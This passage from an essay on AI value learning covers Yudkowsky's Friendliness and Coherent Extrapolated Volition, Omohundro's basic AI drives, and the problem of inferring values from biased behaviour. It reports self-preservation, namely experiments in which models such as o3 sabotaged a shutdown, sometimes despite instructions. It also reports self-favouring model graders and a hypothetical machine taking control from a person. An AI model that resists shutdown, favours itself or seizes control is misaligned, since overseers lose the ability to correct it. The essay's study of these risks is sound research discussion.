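A second mistake is to treat people's safeguards against selfishness as values in themselves. Yudkowsky does not state this outright, but it follows from his argument for the rule that the end does not justify the means. He argued that people need a flat rule because those who think they have found an exception are usually wrong, and usually in their own favour. A machine without that bias would not need the rule for that reason. He also warned in general against giving a machine a final goal that people want only as a means, because the machine then no longer considers what the means was for. For example, a machine whose only goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the solar system into computers and kill everyone who wanted the answer.

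Yudkowsky still wanted a young AI to follow some absolute rules, such as never hiding its thoughts from its programmers, because it could make mistakes without being selfish. If it found an apparently good reason to hide them, it would more likely have malfunctioned than discovered a real exception. He also allowed that some human safeguards might belong in the definition of Friendliness. That makes the second mistake hard to avoid in practice. Many people would still value honesty among friends who were never tempted to cheat, and Ana may not know whether she values it for its own sake or because it restrains her.

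### Would the machine stay Friendly?

Goertzel (2002), who was building his own AI system, doubted that Friendliness would last. He thought that minds naturally rank abstract values above specific ones. Being good to humans is a specific value, so an AI that kept rewriting itself would probably come to rank it below something like respect for life. The AI might then value humans about as much as people value cows, which varies a good deal between cultures. Goertzel admitted that his picture of the mind was only a hypothesis and that nobody could calculate the risk of this happening. He thought the risk was extremely high, and that Yudkowsky must think it was fairly low.

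Yudkowsky's goal was less rigid than this suggests, because the AI was supposed to treat its idea of Friendliness as possibly mistaken and improve it by studying people's reasons. But that flexibility makes the rest of Goertzel's worry harder to dismiss. Moral symmetry requires a relevant difference between humans and other minds, and a very intelligent AI might not find one. Yudkowsky even allowed that the AI might move from the altruism of an ideal human to one suited to minds in general, but he does not say how humans would fare under it.

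### What Fred would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the definition of Friendliness. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. It should act on those wishes only where the wishes agree.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a man named Fred who decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that could examine Fred's mind would predict that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated less, so it would not count the killing among the things he really wants. Yudkowsky used "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they wish they were, and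 he wanted the AI to follow the second.

The 2001 version of the system traces a person's conclusion back to its causes, and the 2004 version predicts what he would conclude without the causes he disowns. Both versions depend on the person disapproving of the right things. If Fred thought he had a duty to his family to kill Steve, more reflection might make him more determined to do it.

The AI also has to combine the wishes of many people. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected self-favouring to cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while shared ideas of fairness would add up. If ten people each cast an extra vote for themselves, nobody gains an advantage. But limited sympathy, such as favouring one's own family, does not cancel out in the same way. If the ten people belong to a family of seven and a family of three, and everyone casts an extra vote for each member of their own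 family, including themselves, members of the larger family get seven extra votes each and members of the smaller one get three.

In the 2004 version, the strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as the number of people who hold it. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. This could protect the family of three, but it could also help a small group of fanatics. He wanted the AI to require much more agreement before steering people towards a particular future than before preventing one, and to stop and call a programmer if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict. He did not want humans to act on such predictions about one another. He thought a friend should accept it if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know what Fred would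 want on reflection.

Yudkowsky predicted that the essay would soon be out of date, and he added in a note that it was outdated after two days. By then he thought that choosing a goal for an AI was easier than making sure the AI had that goal. For instance, an AI that learned to make people smile might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In a 2008 essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he harshly criticized his thinking in 2001, writing that he had kept finding new justifications for the plan he already had. This was the same fault he had hoped to keep out of a machine.

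### Staying switched on

An AI with no self-interest might still try to protect itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep running, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goal. A robot that aims only to win at chess cannot win while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

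Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2001, when he listed survival among the means that serve many different goals. He added that a system that valued its survival only as a means would be just as satisfied if another machine with the same goals arrived from a distant star. He did not think self-preservation was a serious problem for a Friendly AI, because it would value its survival only when that helped people. But a system whose goal is slightly wrong has just as much reason to resist correction as one whose goal is right.

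His idea that an AI should doubt its own goal gives a better answer. Suppose a system is 90% sure that its description of its goal is right, and has a 90% chance of achieving what the description says. Its chance of doing what people want is then 81%. The programmers offer to switch it off and check it. This would make the description 99% likely to be right, but the delay would lower the system's chance of achieving what it says to 85%. The overall chance would rise to 84%, so the system should let them. A system certain of its goal would refuse, because the delay would lower its chance of success from 90% to 85% and the check would add nothing. A machine therefore has a reason to accept correction if it treats its instructions as someone's fallible attempt to say what they want. It loses that reason if it concludes that the check would not make its goal more accurate.

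In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested how language models respond to being shut down. While solving math problems, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the models might only have been trying to finish the task. They found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly gave the shutdown priority.

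Omohundro described this same motive of trying to finish the task, so this explanation does not make the behaviour harmless. It does suggest that clear instructions can sometimes prevent it. Schlatter's team later reported that some models interfered even when told not to, and that wording that evoked self-preservation changed how often they did so. That wording should not have mattered if the models had aimed only at finishing the mathematics.

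### Machines that learned to say "I"

Yudkowsky expected programmers to design an AI whose goals were not centred on itself. Today's language models learn from text written by people whose goals are centred on themselves, and developers then give the models a name and a character. Goertzel pointed out that an AI made by copying a human brain would start with human values, including their flaws. Learning from human writing could pass on some of the same flaws, even though it doesn't copy a brain.

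*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), by Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and a colleague, tested whether language models favour themselves. In about 20,000 queries, four widely used models tended to pair positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than their competitors'. When the researchers told one model that it was another, its preference moved to the name they had given it. This looks very much like a goal that refers to the model itself, although the model will apparently accept any name as its own. Pairing words has no consequences for a model, but the researchers found similar favouritism when models assessed job candidates and software proposals.

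In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, and calculated how much each outcome must matter to explain the choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that such results depend heavily on how researchers put the question. A model that has to pick one of two lives will rank them, even if it would have called them equal given that option. GPT-4o's apparent preference for itself may depend just as heavily on how the question was put.

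Favouritism would matter because companies often use one model to grade the work of others. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models gave higher scores to their own summaries, and favoured them more when they were better at recognising them as their own. The preference can extend to AI writing in general. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4 chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 over human ones 89% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time, though there were only 13 judges.

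Apparent self-favouring may also come from a lack of knowledge. A model that got a question wrong probably can't recognise the right answer, so it may approve of a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg et al., 2026) allowed for this by comparing how often models voted for their own wrong answers and for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the apparent cases of self-favouring remained statistically significant. The bias therefore seems to be real in some cases, but smaller than earlier work suggested.

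The first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared how 285 Americans and several language models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. The models had nothing to lose, so the result is better evidence of the advice they have learned to give than of any sacrifice they would make.

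The models also had a stronger preference for inaction than people did, and most leaned towards answering "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. Cheung and colleagues compared models at different stages of training and concluded that these biases probably came from the later stage that turns a model into a chatbot. In that stage, models learn largely from people's judgements of which answers are good, much as a system might learn Ana's conclusions without her reasons. The study does not show that learning the reasons would have helped. But a person who noticed that she had advised both for and against reporting the same colleague would know she had to change one answer.

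## Can a machine tell people's values from their biases?

Contradictory advice must be partly wrong, but most human behaviour gives no such clear sign of error. This is a problem for value learning, in which an AI system tries to infer what people value from what they do, say and endorse. In one common method, inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's choices and looks for goals that would make them sensible. This method usually assumes that people do what best serves their goals, apart from random mistakes.

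Many mistakes are systematic. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system could predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values. Selfish behaviour raises the same difficulty, because a person who takes more than half when sharing with someone else may care more about herself, or she may believe in equal shares and fail to act on that belief.

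### Seven for Ana, three for Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben share a raffle ticket that wins 10 euros. Ana collects the prize, keeps 7 and gives Ben 3. A simple model says that she chose the split that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1 − a) ln(kept) + a ln(given)

The logarithm, ln, means that each extra euro matters less than the one before. The share of the total weight that Ana gives to Ben is a. Under this formula, her best choice is to give Ben the fraction a of the money, so a must be 0.3. If she cared about Ben as much as herself, a would be 0.5.

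One explanation is that Ana's value is 0.3, and she thinks her own interests count for more. A second is that her value is 0.5 and a bias lowers it by 0.2 whenever she divides money. A third is that she values Ben at only 0.1 and the fear of looking mean adds 0.2. She keeps 7 euros under all three, so watching her divide more prizes will not show which is right. Her choices reveal only the total, which can be split between value and bias in endless ways. But a system that divides the next 10 euros according to her values should keep 7 for her under the first explanation, 5 under the second and 9 under the third.

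A veil of ignorance doesn't answer the question either. Suppose Ana has to divide the money into two shares before a coin toss decides which one is hers. Each share has an even chance of receiving her larger weight or her smaller one, so both have an average weight of 0.5 and she makes them equal, whatever a is. Even a completely selfish Ana would split the money equally, because her utility is logarithmic and she wants to avoid the risk of ending up with very little.

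### Any value fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person as having a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour regardless. So Ana's split is compatible with her wanting only Ben's happiness, if she is bad enough at pursuing it.

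More data would not help, since the theorem applies even if the system can predict what the person would do in every possible situation. Without further assumptions, a system that acts for her also risks a large loss, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Scientists often deal with rival theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

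1. The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
2. She is perfectly rational, and what she wants in every situation is to do exactly what she does.
3. She wants to avoid everything she does, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Any explanation of Ana's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and these three contain little more than that. Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its opposite. The idea that Ana pursues her own good fairly sensibly is about as simple as the idea that she pursues her own ruin and fails in ways that produce the same behaviour.

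These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation must include the exact strength of each bias. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

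The theorem allows that one person can know what another values. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a system infer the rest from enough data.

The theorem also covers only behaviour, so evidence from inside a person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a hand so strong that only one combination of two cards would let Bob beat her. Two opposite goals could explain why she stays in the game. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he holds those two cards. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could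 check whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human, they would first have to know which brain activity stands for which thought.

More optimistic claims usually depend on an assumption of this kind. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, concludes that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". That is possible if choices express values, but under the second explanation of Ana's split, her choice doesn't express her values.

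### Asking Ana

Asking her what she values helps only if the system assumes something about how her answers relate to her values, because speaking is behaviour too.

| Question | Answer that suggests 0.3 is her value | Answer that suggests a bias | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she want to change after seeing her record? | She stands by it | She is dismayed and wants equal shares | Her judgement on reflection is closer to her values than her choices are |
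| How much should a stranger in her position keep? | 7 | 5 | She holds herself and strangers to the same standard |
| Why did she keep 7? | She gives a reason that she also accepts when it favours Ben | She gives a reason that she drops when it favours Ben | Her real values make a difference to what she does |

Suppose the first two explanations are equally likely at first, and Ana says after seeing her record that equal shares are right. If people who value equality say this 90% of the time, and people who value themselves more say it 10% of the time, the chance that she was biased rises to 90%. But people like to sound fair, and if those who value themselves more say it 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 60%. Nobody can measure these percentages without already knowing which people hold which values.

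Ana's answer may also depend on how she is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and some changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Telling Ana she has a bias might therefore cause the regret that the system then takes as evidence. It would be fairer to show her the figures without labelling them.

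The question about strangers has a different weakness. If Ana says that a stranger should keep 5, her apparent double standard reveals a bias only if her values are supposed to apply to everyone in the same way. Someone who just wants more money for herself could also recommend equal shares for everyone else, because she gains nothing when a stranger keeps 7.

Her reasons are easier to check. Suppose she says that she kept more because she walked to the shop to collect the prize. Next time, Ben can walk. If she then gives him 7, she probably meant it. If she keeps 7 again and says it's because she chose the number, she was probably making excuses. But the smoker's reasons for quitting don't change what she does either, and most people would still say that she values her health.

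### Biases that leave a trace

A system can do better if its designers tell it what kind of bias to look for. Evans and colleagues built a model of people who give too much weight to rewards that come soon. In one version, a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. She then prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, because the later sum counts as only 55. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, since these count as about 3.4 and 3.2. When the thirtieth day comes, she will switch to the 100 dollars. A steady preference for money now would not produce this reversal, so the reversal is evidence of the bias.

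In one of their examples, someone chooses between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop on three trips. She ends up at the doughnut shop twice, but on the other trip she takes a longer route to the café that doesn't pass the doughnut shop. The model gives a 59% chance that she prefers the café, whereas a model without the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. That is close to an even split, so the people's answers matched the model's mainly in not clearly favouring either option. Evans and colleagues also recognise that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. If most judges thought it normal to keep 7 euros out of 10, a system that copied them would treat Ana's self-preference as a value.

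Ana's bias leaves no trace because it is the same every time. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about mistaken perceptions. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but a user mistakes half of its failures for successes. She thinks it succeeds 70% of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds that often. An observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess which of the two users she is.

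Confirmation bias is easier to detect because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues show that if a user starts out confident in an option, an observer can make it fail repeatedly and see whether she keeps choosing it. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away. The proof assumes that both users otherwise learn and choose in a known way, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. The observer must also know what counts as a failure, so the test suits a mistake about facts, such as how many hours Ben worked on the boat, much better than a disagreement about how much he matters.

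Making an assumption about what someone wants can likewise reveal what they believe. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same behaviour can generally be explained by more than one combination of rewards, beliefs and patience. But assuming that a player who is serving wants to win the game makes it easier to work out what she believes about her chances.

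In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) try to measure concern for others directly. In their model, each agent adds other agents' rewards to its own, multiplied by a number that is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for one that values others' rewards as much as its own, and negative for a spiteful one. Many combinations of private goals and altruism could explain an agent's behavior in a single group, but observing the same agents in several groups can rule most of these out, since an explanation that fits one group may fail in another.

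This is real progress on separating what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. But the model has no term for a bias in the altruism number, so it would treat Ana's lower concern for Ben as a fact about her whether or not it came from a bias. It also assumes that each agent cares equally about everyone it meets. People with limited sympathy don't, so a parent would seem inconsistent if she met strangers in one group and her own children in another.

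Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings have a related problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that modelling people's systematic irrationality can improve inferences about what they want. It criticises methods that discount every answer given when bias is likely, because some people avoid the bias. Such a method would discount everything Ana said about sharing money with Ben, even statements against her own interests, which are probably the best evidence of her values.

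### Can evolution draw the line?

One could instead define human values as the preferences that people evolved to have, and use evolutionary psychology to identify them. This approach can treat a preference as an error when circumstances have changed since it evolved. A taste for sugar was useful when sugar was rare, but now it makes people ill, so a system might help them resist it. The definition also includes both the wish for all the money in the bank and the sense of fairness that restrains it.

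However, the approach does not determine how much of each Ana should have. A bias that brings her extra money may be working as selection favoured, so the approach gives little reason to call it an error, even if Ana would like to be rid of it. Hostility to outsiders might count as a value for the same reason. A defender can say that people also evolved the ability to reflect on their inclinations and change them. But then reflection makes the correction, as in Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

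Other arguments use evolution to cast doubt on values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, argue that designers have to deal with these debunking arguments whether they want an AI to follow people's preferences, the result of a vote or a moral standard. For example, if evolution explains some voters' hostility to outsiders, that might be a reason not to count those preferences. But a system that accepts such arguments too readily could become dangerous. Dale and Saad imagine one that learns to reject prejudice against animals because it comes from tribal instincts, then rejects the importance of friends and family for the same reason. They think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much.

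Their remedy is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a small version, three copies of GPT-4 might play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The designers would give them invented evidence that people believe early death is bad only because of evolution. They would then ask the members to vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, without telling them that the person is imaginary. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted no.

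This might well prevent a single clever argument from causing a disaster, if the members don't all miss the same flaws. It is less useful for finding biases. If the whole parliament must agree to change a 7–3 split, one member who thinks 0.3 is Ana's true value can block the change. Dale and Saad admit that their approach is less attractive where doing nothing is dangerous, as when driving on a motorway.

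### Agreeing on a rule

Perhaps a machine does not need to know Ana's true values. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, instead of trying to identify the true moral principles. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

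The raffle prize shows why this is attractive. Suppose a system chooses the split that maximizes the sum of Ana's and Ben's formulas. If each gives the other a weight of 0.3, their self-preferences cancel out and each gets 5 euros. The split is the same whether 0.3 is a value or a bias, so the system doesn't need to distinguish the two.

If Ben gives Ana a weight of 0.5, however, the same method gives her 6 euros and him 4. She gains by being more selfish than he is, so it matters again whether her selfishness is a bias. The woman Hampton described would do even worse than Ben. If she gave all the weight to her husband and he gave her 0.3, she would get 1.50 euros and he would get 8.50.

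A fixed rule that people split shared prizes equally avoids this problem, but many rules that people accept are unfair, such as one that gives a low-born hunter at most a third of the game. Negotiation can also favour whoever can most easily walk away, and may leave out people who have no voice in it. Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments could also apply to beliefs about fairness, and so affect which procedures seem fair. Designers who rely on agreement therefore still have to judge whose self-interest the procedure should restrain.

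### Who decides what counts as a bias?

Saying that a bias takes 0.2 from Ana's concern for Ben implies that her concern would be 0.5 if it matched her values. If the only argument for this is that people ought to count others equally, it is a moral judgement presented as a discovery about Ana. Even if Sidgwick and Cottingham agreed about everything Ana has ever done, Sidgwick might accept this judgement, while Cottingham would say that a person can favour herself to some extent without making a mistake.

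Economists face the same choice. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) considers people whose preferences may change between learning about their options and choosing one. If the change comes from temptation, the paper suggests judging their welfare by their earlier preferences. If it comes from illness or parenthood, the later ones seem more appropriate. A woman who starts keeping more money because she has a baby might, for a while, make the same choices as a woman who does so because she has started gambling. Calling only the second change a lapse requires a view about what is worth caring about.

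Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this objection, and compare their result to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. But some assumptions are much easier to accept than others. Ana probably doesn't want her share to depend on a false belief about Ben's hours, and a system can correct that belief without deciding how selfish she is allowed to be. It can also rely on her own standards rather than its designers', though that doesn't help a woman who believes she deserves nothing.

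A system could also remain uncertain. If it assigns equal probability to the first two explanations of the raffle split and averages them, it will give Ben a weight of 0.4 and keep 6 euros for Ana. That is a reasonable compromise, but the equal probabilities are an assumption too, and a system that assigned some probability to the third explanation would keep more for her.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine trying to serve an irrational person's preferences has a reason to take control away from her, since it could pursue them better than she does. A safer system would show Ana the bias it suspects and let her decide. That seems right when she is spending her own money. But half of the raffle prize belongs to Ben, so leaving the decision to Ana lets one side judge the dispute.
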